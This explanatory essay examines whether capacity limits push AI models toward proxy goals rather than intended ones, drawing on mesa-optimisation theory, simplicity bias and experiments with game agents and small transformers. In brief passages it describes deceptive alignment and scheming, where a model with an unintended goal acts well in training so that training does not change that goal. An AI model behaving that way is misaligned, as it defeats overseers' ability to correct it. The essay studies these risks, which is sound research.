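# Do capacity limits make AI models learn proxies tied to their training data instead of general goals?

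## What a learned goal is and what limits a model's capacity

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers want, have deliberately produced it in small game-playing agents and look for signs of it in large language models. Its cause is less settled. One explanation is that a model without enough capacity to learn the full goal learns a proxy that needs less capacity and scores about as well in training. If so, a larger model should do better. Whether this explanation is right depends a good deal on what "goal" and "capacity" mean, and both words have several meanings.

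The usual illustration is a hypothetical maze agent from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Rewarding it for reaching anything red would have produced exactly the same rewards. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably walk to the blue door, reliably walk to the red objects, or wander around and reach neither.

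"Reach a door" is the intended goal, which the designers want the model to pursue in every situation, including those absent from training. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earned about the same score in training but can require different actions in other situations. The maze with blue doors and stray red objects is a distinguishing case because the two goals require different actions in it. Moving the agent from the training mazes to such a maze is a distribution shift. The training mazes contain no distinguishing cases, so they fit both goals equally well, which is called underdetermination.

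*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these ideas formally. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. The distribution shift is dangerous when distinguishing mazes make up a small share α of training and a large share β of the mazes the model is given later.

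Underdetermination is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy in every maze loses nothing on non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 on each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy scores well enough for training to stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim only that this can happen, and their theorem does not predict which of the policies within ε of the best score training will find.

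In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in what amounts to a working version of the red-door maze, where the reward was always a yellow diagonal line. They then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designers meant "line" or "yellow", and the training data are consistent with both.

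*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) suggests that such agents do not simply learn colour before shape. It reports on more than 1,000 agents trained on a simplified version of the maze. When the red line was swapped for a green one, many agents took the green line and others still took the yellow gem, although the training runs differed only in the random seed, which fixes the network's starting parameters and the mazes it sees. A yellow pixel is a mixture of red and green, and the agents seem to have picked out the line through one colour channel or the other, more or less arbitrarily. The correlation behind this explanation is decent, with an R² of 0.56, but weaker than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected. In a batch of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while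 still navigating well. All these agents had the same kind of network and went through the same training procedure, so their goals varied even though their capacity did not.

Besides chance, a simplicity bias in training also breaks such ties. Among the functions that fit the data, training tends to find those with a short description, where description length is the number of bits needed to specify a rule, a goal or a policy. Designers can strengthen this bias by penalising large parameters, but Hubinger and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks show it without any penalty. The bias favours simpler goals, whether or not they are the intended ones. In the maze, it would probably favour the proxy, because an agent that receives pixels can read "red" from a single channel but has to assemble "door" from shapes.

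### What it means for a model to have a goal

A model's "goal" can mean any of three objectives, which Hubinger and colleagues named. The base objective is the score that training uses to compare versions of the model, such as 1 for reaching a door. The mesa-objective is a criterion represented inside the model, which the model uses to choose between possible outputs. The behavioural objective is the one that an observer with perfect methods of inference would infer from the model's behaviour. In the maze, the base objective matches what the designers want. Often it does not, which is a separate problem called reward misspecification.

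Training affects the mesa-objective only indirectly. In the idealised picture of Hubinger and colleagues, the model chooses its policy π(θ) to maximise the expected value of the mesa-objective M, while training chooses the parameters θ to maximise the expected value of the base objective, B(π(θ)). M affects the expected value of B only through the actions it leads to. In their example, a button always turns on a lamp after a ten-second delay, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model whose mesa-objective is button presses and a model whose mesa-objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot favour one over the other. The data do contain evidence that the reward depends on the lamp, because it arrives when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press. But that evidence doesn't affect the score, because it doesn't change what either model does.

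A model may also have no mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe needs only a short list of fixed rules. A trained network can likewise be a collection of heuristics, which are simple rules that work in a limited range of situations and that the model does not derive from a goal at run time. For example, an agent could solve every training maze by following the rule "turn towards the reddest part of the image", without representing any outcome as a goal.

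One can still assign a behavioural objective to such a system, but it may be trivial. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Langosco and colleagues tried to rule out trivial cases with a statistical test that counts a path through the environment as goal-directed if it is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of arbitrary fixed ones. In a small gridworld, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when a memorised route left it stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable at larger scales.

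In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model performs that task well in the setting at hand, whether or not it represents the goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy must consistently select its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of how the world changes and how much reward follows, can meet this definition by design. For networks without such labelled parts, the paper cites scattered signs of planning and calls its extent an open question. Most experiments on proxy goals record only what the agent does, so they establish only a behavioural objective. This is enough to show that a model goes to the wrong object, but it is weak evidence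 about what the model would do in a kind of maze it was neither trained nor tested in.

### Three limits under one name

A model's capacity is the range of functions that it can represent and that training can find. The number of parameters and the amount of computation per output limit which functions it can represent. Experiments have separated these two limits from each other and from the limit on what training can find.

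The number of parameters limits how long a description a model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined by the paper's estimate. No comparable figure exists for goals, but a goal that takes many bits to specify has to fit in the same parameters.

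Computation per output limits how much the model can work out at run time. Looped models show the difference neatly, because they pass each input through the same layers several times and so gain computation without gaining parameters. The experiments in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) had small networks memorise invented biographies, and storage stayed near 2 bits per parameter whether the network made one pass or four. On a task of nested modular arithmetic, which the network had to solve without writing out intermediate steps, looping changed a great deal. These are the accuracies at the hardest setting:

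| Distinct layers | Passes | Layers of computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8% |

Looping alone took the two-layer network from 21.5% to 98.1% at the easiest setting. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites another group's finding that looping helps more on reasoning benchmarks than on memorisation benchmarks.

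*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse experiment, adding parameters while keeping computation fixed. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Adding blocks kept improving the models' recall, such as memorising a phone book, but their reasoning levelled off. The paper also proves that if a single-layer model is too narrow, no number of extra blocks lets it decide in general whether a two-step path joins two given points in a network, although an ordinary model only slightly wider can.

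Neither parameter count nor computation explains one result in the table. The twelve-layer network in the last row does as much computation as the three-layer network with four passes, and it has four times as many distinct layers. In principle it can do everything the smaller network does, since its layers could be four identical copies of those three. But it scored 34.8%, against 92.2% for the smaller network, so training did not find a good solution that was available to it. *CHASE* (2026) reports the same pattern in Mamba, a different architecture, where four layers looped six times reached 99.35% and 24 distinct layers reached 37.45%.

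Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Training methods such as gradient descent improve a model in small steps, so they can reach an algorithm only if the score rises nearly all the way along some path to it. These experiments show that a bigger network can fail where a smaller one succeeds, for reasons unrelated to what it can represent. They do not show that intended goals are hard to reach, because arithmetic puzzles are very different from goals.

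A lookup table is the extreme case. It stores a separate answer for each input, so it can have any number of parameters, but the only algorithm it runs is lookup. A large enough table would collect every reward in the red-door mazes. It would have no entry for an image of a blue door it had not been given before, and hence no goal, intended or proxy. Adding rows for more training mazes would not change this.

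### Two senses of "general"

The hope that larger models acquire more general goals conflates having skills that work in new situations with keeping the intended goal there. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed treating these as separate axes. On this view, more robustness is sometimes worse, because a system that stays competent in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working competently.

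Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fails in both ways. It learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world, where it could follow an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles and followed its partner, even though it could observe the negative reward it was getting. It would have scored better by standing still. In a better-known case, agents in the platform game CoinRun run past the coin to the end of the level, so they still play skilfully but don't pursue the intended goal.

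Making an agent more skilled does not necessarily make it pursue the right goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of what is rewarding. Better predictions about the world should make the agent more competent in unfamiliar situations. But if its reward model is systematically biased, those predictions also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

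A small agent that ignores blue doors might be pursuing red things, or it might be unable to recognise a blue door. Shah and colleagues count only the first as goal misgeneralisation, because they require the model to have the capabilities that the intended goal needs in the new setting. They would check for those capabilities by seeing whether a little extra tuning brings out the intended behaviour. Without such a check, researchers who find that a larger model does better can't tell whether it learned the intended goal or only recognises doors better.

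The question is whether raising capacity moves a model from the proxy goal to the intended goal when the training data stay fixed. If the data also changed, the added examples could explain the shift, because a few mazes with blue doors could cause it in a model of any size. "Capacity" has to refer to a specific limit, since adding parameters, adding computation and widening what training can reach are different interventions. The evidence has to come from cases where the two goals lead to different behavior and the smaller model could have pursued the intended goal but did not. In the red-door maze, a larger network receives no more information about doors than a smaller one, and both goals are short enough to fit in either. Size could help there only by changing which of the two equally rewarded goals training finds.

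## The argument that limited capacity produces proxy goals

Hubinger and colleagues give four capacity-related reasons why a model might not learn the intended goal. The goal may be too complex for the model to represent or too slow to use at run time. It may also take longer to describe than a wrong goal that scores equally well, or it may develop later in training. They offer these as hypotheses and report no experiments. All four concern models that have a mesa-objective. Because they compare that objective with the base objective, they apply to the intended goal only where the training score reflects what the designers want, as in the red-door maze.

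A mesa-objective has to fit inside the model, so a network that can't represent a complex base objective can at best pursue an approximation of it. Capacity here mostly means the number of parameters. In a weaker version of the argument, the network could represent the base objective but has trouble learning it. Hubinger and colleagues expect approximations to become more common as that difficulty grows.

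*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a model approximately aligned if its objective matches the base objective up to some error, and proxy aligned if it pursues something else that went along with the base objective in training. Approximate alignment is the most literal form of the claim that a model lacks the capacity for the intended goal, but it does not predict a proxy. For example, a proxy-aligned cleaning robot might maximise the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans floors, so the robot scores well, but given the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner and cleans well until it finds soil to collect in a potted plant. Neither robot's objective is an imprecise version of "clean floors", and better eyesight and planning would help the second robot find the plant sooner without correcting its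 goal.

In the maze, an agent with a crude concept of a door might miss doors that it approaches from the side. Those misses lower its reward, and a larger network could reduce them. An agent that goes to anything red loses no reward in training, so a larger network has no error to reduce. The two cases are not sharply distinct, because "something red" is also a very crude approximation of "door". Capacity matters only when the difference between the approximation and the goal lowers the training score. This kind of approximation error disappears once a model is large enough to represent the goal and training finds it.

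### Reasons to learn a proxy even when the intended goal fits

A model that pursues the intended goal directly has to work out which actions serve it every time it acts. Training can save the model that work by giving it a proxy that usually serves the goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation and illustrate it with human evolution, which selects for reproductive success and has given people proxies such as food, company and freedom from pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe makes it slightly less likely to have children in twenty years' time, but a child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid the injury without making that inference. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

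The argument depends on a fairly stable causal link between the proxy and the training score. Run-time computation must also be scarce enough that saving some of it leads to noticeably better plans. A model pursuing a proxy can then outscore one pursuing the intended goal, even if the proxy is sometimes wrong. The relevant limit is computation per output, which extra parameters do not ease. Hubinger and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger in complex environments, where there are more candidate proxies and more to pre-compute.

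However, a model could store a shortcut as a fact instead of a goal. It could store "food helps reproduction" and still have reproduction as its only goal, much as people brush their teeth every night without thinking through the causes of tooth decay. Storing both the fact and the final goal takes a few more bits than storing the shortcut as a goal, but hardly any more computation. Scarce computation therefore explains why a model would store shortcuts, but whether it stores them as goals depends on description length.

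Pre-computation might also extend from goals to actions. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a follow-up post by Hubinger, considers the fastest program for a given task, and a commenter objects that such a program would not search for good actions, because a direct rule would give the same actions sooner. Hubinger replies that this fails when the tasks are varied enough. For instance, he would be surprised if anything much beat a search method such as gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. If both are right, very scarce computation produces heuristics and no goal, and proxy goals arise in a middle range where a model has enough computation for some search but not enough to derive everything from the intended goal. Giving a very large model more computation per output shrinks the proxy's advantage, but reverses it only if the proxy makes mistakes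 in training.

If many goals fit the training data, most of them are unintended, and some of those are probably shorter to describe than the intended one. Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to favour short descriptions, then favours those goals over the intended one. This argument doesn't depend on a limit on the number of parameters, so it applies fully to a very large model if training still has that bias.

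*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a short online post, offers a geometric intuition for why training might favour simpler goals. A goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more of them free to vary, so the parameter settings that implement it fill a larger region, and training is more likely to find one of them. Suppose, as an idealisation, that one goal takes 10 bits to specify and another takes 60, and that each additional bit halves the region. The region for the longer goal is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times smaller. Enlarging the network does not change this ratio, because the added free parameters enlarge both regions by the same factor. The post reports no measurements. It also notes that parameters encode policies, so the intuition works only if simple goals tend to come with simple policies.

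*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* applies the same reasoning to the extreme case, the shortest program that succeeds at a task. It argues that if the task is complex enough, this program is probably a powerful optimiser with a very simple objective, and that very few simple objectives match the intended one. According to a footnote, the argument does not carry over directly to real machine learning, where training does not search all programs in order of length.

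The remaining argument concerns the order in which the parts of a network develop. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the score given the current values of all the others, so a part that is useful only in combination with other parts tends to appear after them. The cleaning robot needs a model of how its actions lead to sweeping in order to maximise sweeping, but to pursue clean floors by sweeping, it also needs a model of how sweeping affects the floor. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a network to become competent at pursuing proxies before it becomes aligned, if it ever does. They call the argument informal, and it depends on the network's computation dividing neatly into such parts.

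This limit is on what training can find, so it applies even to a very large network trained by gradient descent. Size may still matter, because a larger network might have a gradual path to the intended goal that a smaller one lacks. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training, cautions that intuitions about which changes small steps can reach are unreliable when there are so many parameters to adjust. It compares these intuitions to the old one that eyes could not have evolved.

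The order of learning predicts the final goal only if something stops the model from replacing the goal it learned first. Perfect agreement between the proxy and the intended goal in training would do that, because once the proxy earns the full reward, no small step towards the intended goal raises the score. A comment below *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that the order of learning may matter more than which goal is simplest. Some evidence indicates that training history affects later preferences. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to pursue either one goal object or two in succession, and its method for predicting their later preferences from this history fits well with only a few parameters. But the history in those experiments is the sequence of tasks the researchers set, not the order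 in which parts of a network form.

### "Both a blessing and a curse"

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a large capacity may be "both a blessing and a curse". It makes approximation error less likely, but it also makes a mesa-optimiser more likely, because a wider range of algorithms includes more that perform search. Unlike a network of heuristics, a mesa-optimiser has an objective of its own, which can be wrong.

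Neither half of the remark implies that capacity turns proxies into intended goals. According to a footnote, the effect on other forms of misalignment is unclear. The footnote's example is deceptive alignment, in which a model with an unintended objective behaves well in training so that training will not change that objective. The paper also describes a case that more ability would make worse. A robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence cleans rooms only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist. If it learned where the dirt goes, it would stop cleaning. A tight limit on size also rewards compressed policies, which can be more general.

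### An invented bit budget

A small made-up example shows how capacity and training data interact. A model has a budget of B bits. The intended goal costs 60 bits and the proxy costs 10, and the model spends whatever is left on skill:

skill = 1 − 2^(−bits/50)

Each additional 50 bits halves the remaining gap to perfect skill. The training score is skill multiplied by agreement, the share of training cases in which the model's goal and the intended goal call for the same action. Training selects the goal with the higher score. None of these numbers comes from a real model.

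| Budget B | Intended goal | Proxy, 98% agreement | Proxy, 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.713 |
| 200 | 0.856 | 0.910 | 0.928 |
| 294 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.999 |

With a budget of 100 bits, the proxy leaves 90 bits for skill and the intended goal leaves 40. The proxy scores higher, 0.70 to 0.43, although it is wrong in 2% of cases. With 500 bits, skill is almost perfect with either goal, so the proxy's 2% error rate gives the intended goal the higher score, 0.998 to 0.979. The two scores are equal near 294 bits. In this example, the small model learns the proxy and the large one learns the intended goal, as proponents of the capacity argument expect.

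The crossover depends on how often the goals disagree in training. Let d be the share of training cases in which they do, and let x be the proxy-seeker's distance from perfect skill. The intended goal leaves 50 fewer bits for skill, so its distance is 2x. The scores are equal when (1 − d)(1 − x) = 1 − 2x, which gives x = d/(1 + d) and a crossover at

B = 10 + 50 · log₂((1 + d)/d)

The crossover comes at 294 bits with disagreement in 2% of cases, at 458 bits with 0.2%, and at 624 bits with 0.02%. With no disagreement there is no crossover, and the proxy scores higher at every budget, by 0.29 at 100 bits and by 0.001 at 500. Its skill rises from 0.71 to 0.999 over that range, so the larger model pursues the wrong goal more competently. Real training stops a little short of the best score, so a lead of 0.001 may be too small to affect the result. In that case, biases and chance determine which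 goal the model learns, and the larger budget still creates no pressure toward the intended one.

Hubinger argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the biases of training determine which one the model learns. Accurate labels do not solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it, and both policies are optimal on the training data. In two of the gridworlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, agents scored highly on non-distinguishing mazes under every training method and every mixture of mazes, so those scores could not be used to tell which agents had learned the proxy.

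In this example, extra capacity therefore helps only if training contains cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Designers can add such cases deliberately, which is one use of adversarial training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this works only if, for every wrong objective that training reaches more easily than the right one, there is a situation in which the two conflict and the model does better by following the right one. If how easily training reaches an objective depends only on its length in bits, they argue, meeting this condition gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. A 60-bit goal could have up to about 2⁶⁰ shorter rivals.

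The number of cases need not grow that fast, since one case can rule out many rival goals. If each case ruled out half of the remaining goals, about 60 cases would be enough. But it is hard to choose such cases without knowing which goals the model might learn. *Scheming AIs* adds that such training is most dependable before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a wrong goal might choose the rewarded action for strategic reasons and keep its goal.

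### Is the intended goal expensive?

The capacity argument assumes that the intended goal takes much more capacity to represent than the proxy. That is plausible for a small network that starts from random parameters and receives only pixels, but less so for a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human writing. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the capacity needed is especially high when a model's inputs contain little information about how to pursue the objective. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so a brain that valued genetic fitness would have needed an innate model of it. A language model has much more information about its intended goal, because people write constantly about what they want and why.

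The paper also describes a model whose objective points to something the model already represents, so the goal needs only as many bits as the pointer. If a pointer reduced the intended goal in the invented example from 60 bits to 15, the crossover at 98% agreement would fall from 294 bits to about 120. With 100% agreement, the proxy would still be narrowly favored because it needs only 10 bits. If the pointer needed fewer bits than the proxy, the intended goal would be favored at every budget, even if no cases distinguished the two goals.

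*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) offers the hopeful conjecture that a pretrained model may already represent the relevant values so well that the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to human feedback, in which case training would smooth away the errors in that feedback. In support, it cites findings that neural networks learn simpler functions earlier and favour them in general. Those findings suggest that a model will learn a simple rule, but they don't show that the intended rule is the simple one.

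Pretraining also makes some proxies easy to specify. A model that has learned what correct code is has probably also learned what a human reviewer would accept, and a pointer to one may be as short as a pointer to the other. Where reviewers make mistakes, "what the reviewer would accept" fits the training data better than "correct". Pretraining therefore weakens the premise that the intended goal takes much longer to specify than its alternatives, but it doesn't guarantee that the intended goal is the shortest.

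### Do goals and skills compete for bits?

The example also assumes that training divides a single fixed capacity between a goal and the skill to pursue it. Gradient descent does not do this explicitly. A large language model also has room for billions of bits, so using 50 fewer on a goal would free almost no capacity for skill. Real goals may take up far more than 60 bits, but nobody has measured them.

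*Scheming AIs* questions whether a model's goals can be separated from its ability to pursue them. Some discussions of misaligned models assume a "goal slot" next to a general engine for achieving goals, so that changing what is in the slot immediately redirects the engine. Its author doubts that humans are built this way and leaves open whether models are. If a model's motivations are instead a tangle of local heuristics and competing impulses, the same parameters may carry both what the model pursues and how it pursues it, and the goal would not take up a separate share of the model's capacity.

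There is better evidence for a different trade-off, between the length of a rule and the errors it makes on the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest complete description of the data. An idealised learner chooses the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. The size of the model does not appear. A longer rule becomes worthwhile when there are more examples, because the errors of a shorter one add up.

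Suppose we treat each of the invented goals as a rule for predicting the right action. The intended rule is always right, while the proxy is right 98% of the time and assigns its predictions exactly that confidence. Encoding the right actions then takes about 0.14 more bits per example with the proxy than with the intended rule. The intended rule itself takes 50 more bits to describe, so its total becomes shorter after about 354 examples. If the proxy made no errors, its total would stay shorter however many examples there were.

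Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The colour of the digit was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more, and they switched earlier when colour was less reliable. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all set-ups, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory predicts a jump.

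That figure is slightly less impressive than it looks, because they estimate L from how quickly a network learns each clue when it is the only one available, so learning speed affects both the prediction and the result. The networks were also classifiers trained from random parameters, and a rule for labelling digits is not a goal in the stricter senses. Still, these experiments measure a trade-off that is only assumed in the bit-budget argument, and they show that changing the amount of data moves the networks from one rule to the other.

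More data sometimes reduced reliance on shape. In another set-up, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than shape did, but only in the training environments. Learning the watermarks meant memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermarks as the data increased. If shape is the intended rule, simplicity bias kept networks from abandoning it until there were enough examples to justify the longer, less general alternative.

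## The argument that limited capacity forces general rules

Limited capacity could also have the opposite effect and force a model to learn general rules. A model that is too small to store an answer for every training case can score well only by finding a rule that covers them. That rule also gives answers for cases that weren't in the training data. If so, a large model has less need to generalise because it can memorise the answers instead.

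Hubinger and colleagues also make this argument in the paper that gives the capacity-related reasons for proxies. Their example is a model that must output a path through one long, complicated maze. A program that lists every turn would be long, but a fairly short program can find a path through any maze. If training favours short programs, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even though the model was trained on only one maze.

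Capacity forces a model to learn the general rule only when the model has room for the rule but not for the memorized answer. Suppose the route through a maze passes 1,000 forks with two branches each, so the list of turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general solver takes 400. A model with room for 600 bits can hold only the solver, and one with room for 300 can hold neither. A model with room for 5,000 bits can hold either, so capacity doesn't determine which it learns, and the solver has an advantage only if training favors short descriptions. With 50 such mazes, the lists take 50,000 bits and the solver still takes 400, so only the solver fits across a much wider range of capacities. Variety in the training data therefore matters at least as much as the size of the model.

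A general rule also requires the cases to have something in common. Hubinger and colleagues contrast chess, where one general strategy works across a vast number of positions, with a classifier trained on random noise, where there is no pattern to compress.

The solver needs fewer parameters than a stored list but more computation, because it has to explore the maze to find a path, while reading out a list takes almost no work at run time. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly hypothesise that a penalty on description length favours models that search, and that a penalty on computation time disfavours them. A small network usually has both fewer parameters and less computation per output. The limit on parameters favours the solver, but the limit on computation favours the list, so we can't conclude that small models generalise without knowing which limit constrains them.

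### Stored heuristics against search at run time

Hubinger and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of when training should produce a system that searches. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still under consideration. Any given standard of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them in advance by selecting well-tuned heuristics, or the trained model can supply them at run time by searching for a good action. The best division of labour is

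x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of different task instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- P is the total optimisation that training supplies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimisation that the trained model supplies in each instance by searching at run time.
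- f(x) is what training must spend to produce a model capable of x bits of search. It cannot exceed P.
- argmaxₓ selects the value of x that makes the bracket largest, and x* is that value.

Training uses f(x) of its total P to produce a search ability of x, which leaves P − f(x) for tuning heuristics. That remainder has to be spread over all N instances, while the full x is available in each one.

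Take P = 1000 and f(x) = 10x, so that each bit of search costs ten bits of training and x can be at most 100. These are the bits of optimisation that each task receives:

| Number of tasks N | Heuristics only (x = 0) | Half the budget on search (x = 50) | Search only (x = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

With 5 tasks, stored heuristics beat search by 200 bits to 100, but with 100 tasks, search wins by 100 to 10. The two strategies are equal at N = 10, because each bit of search takes 10 bits of P. Longer training doesn't change this threshold, since doubling P doubles what either strategy can deliver.

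The choice between search and heuristics is all-or-nothing only because each additional bit from search is assumed to take the same amount of capacity. If each additional bit takes more capacity than the last, say f(x) = x²/10, the best choice with 5 tasks is x = 25. Each task then gets 212.5 bits, 187.5 from heuristics and 25 from search, which is slightly better than heuristics alone. Under this assumption, the same reasoning predicts a mixture of the two.

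The formula has no term for the number of parameters. Limited run-time computation does cap x, as noted in a footnote, but this makes search less useful. If a small network were limited to 5 bits of search, each of 100 tasks would receive 14.5 bits, compared with 100 bits for a network without that cap. The formula therefore supports the claim that varied training favours search, but not the claim that small networks search more.

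Two of the argument's assumptions drew objections when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted it online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. The first is that f(x) barely depends on the environment, because search works in much the same way everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false", since many search problems that are hard in general become easy when they have a particular structure, and a good searcher needs to exploit that structure. Hubinger and colleagues replied that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard that optimisation is. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither side offered evidence.

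The other assumption is that every task needs its own policy. Another commenter pointed to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that does well on many tasks by predicting text the same way each time. When tasks share a policy, the tuning does not have to be divided among them. In the extreme case, where one policy serves all 100 tasks in the example, each task benefits from the full 1,000 bits of tuning, while search provides only 100. This is probably the more damaging objection, because people train large models on tasks that overlap a great deal.

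### Could heuristics be enough?

Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, raised a broader doubt in the same discussion. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network without built-in search could play chess well only by learning something like a tree search, which works through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Shah answered that a network with enough time and space becomes a lookup table, which could store perfect play. Even with less than that, his intuition was that a large enough network, trained with all the computing power then in the world, could play well using a very large set of heuristics.

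He also suspected that if a network does perform something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would not. This prediction fits the idea that only small models need general methods.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the disagreement was one of degree. They cited AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines a trained network with a tree search written by its designers. They believed that without the search, the network plays chess at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. In their view, heuristics work well even in a varied environment, and adding search improves performance further.

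Another commenter then described a game in which heuristics seemingly cannot help. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to an initially empty string. After each turn, the SHA-256 function scrambles the string. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern for heuristics to use, so a player has to compute what the moves produce. Shah conceded the point and restricted his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he admitted he could not yet define.

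The concession may have been larger than necessary, because ten choices between two letters allow only 1,024 different games, and a modest lookup table covers all of them. A table can't cover the commenter's alternative version, in which a single player starts from a random string, because there are far too many starting strings. About half of all move sequences win from any given start, so a searcher needs to try only two on average, but it must compute the scrambling function up to ten times for each. The game shows that some tasks require computation at run time. It is still an open question how many of the tasks that people train models on are like this.

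Shah also had reservations about how well search generalises. Search gives good results in a new situation only if the model can identify its options, predict what each would lead to and judge how good that would be. AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, did not take AlphaZero's approach, and Shah saw them as cases where designers left most of the optimisation to training.

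### Small transformers and four missing sums

*Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) reports the clearest recent experiment in favour of small models. Barron and White trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on single-digit addition and subtraction. They withheld four of the 200 possible problems, those that combine 5 and 7: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They also trained separate networks of the same designs to reproduce 50 statements about countries' capital cities. This task requires memory, because knowing 49 of the capitals doesn't help a network work out the fiftieth.

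The three smallest networks each had one layer and differed only in width, and the largest had six layers. Barron and White gave each network ten attempts at each withheld problem.

| Network | Parameters (arithmetic) | Addition | Subtraction | Withheld problems | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n14 | 1,460 | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| n28 | 5,260 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| n56 | 19,940 | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
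| Six-layer | 10.63 million | 98% | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

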